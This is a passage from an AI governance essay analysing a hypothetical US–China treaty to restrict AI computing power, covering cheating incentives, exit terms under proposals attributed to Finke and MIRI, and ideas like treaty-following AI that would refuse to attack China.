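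The announcement also makes cheating more tempting. In the example based on Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a government that expects to gain more from being the only one to race has to be surer that its rival is holding back. Inspections that were good enough before the announcement may therefore not be good enough after it, even if they are just as reliable. A Chinese government that expected this might try to discredit the panel or delay its announcement.

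Under Finke's agreement, the United States would normally remain bound until 2035 and could then refuse an extension, and China would have two years to prepare. Under MIRI's, China could veto any relaxation, so the United States could leave only by giving up or disabling its large clusters of chips. Plan A would leave the two countries with about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, and each would depend on the other's willingness to destroy that computing power. That willingness came largely from a fear of losing control, and the panel has just removed that fear.

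The parties could avoid an all-or-nothing choice if each limit could end separately. They could drop restrictions meant only to prevent loss of control, while Germany kept the delay on dangerous weights and China kept a limit on how quickly either side could pull ahead. Brazil would need more, such as a vote on when to lift that last limit.

Alignment research might also help meet China's condition. Alexander describes governments giving aligned AI control over nuclear missiles late in Plan A, so that it can refuse an unjustified order to launch. In 2033 the United States could offer China treaty-following AI that would refuse to attack China, if the United States could also prove that it had kept no other kind of AI.
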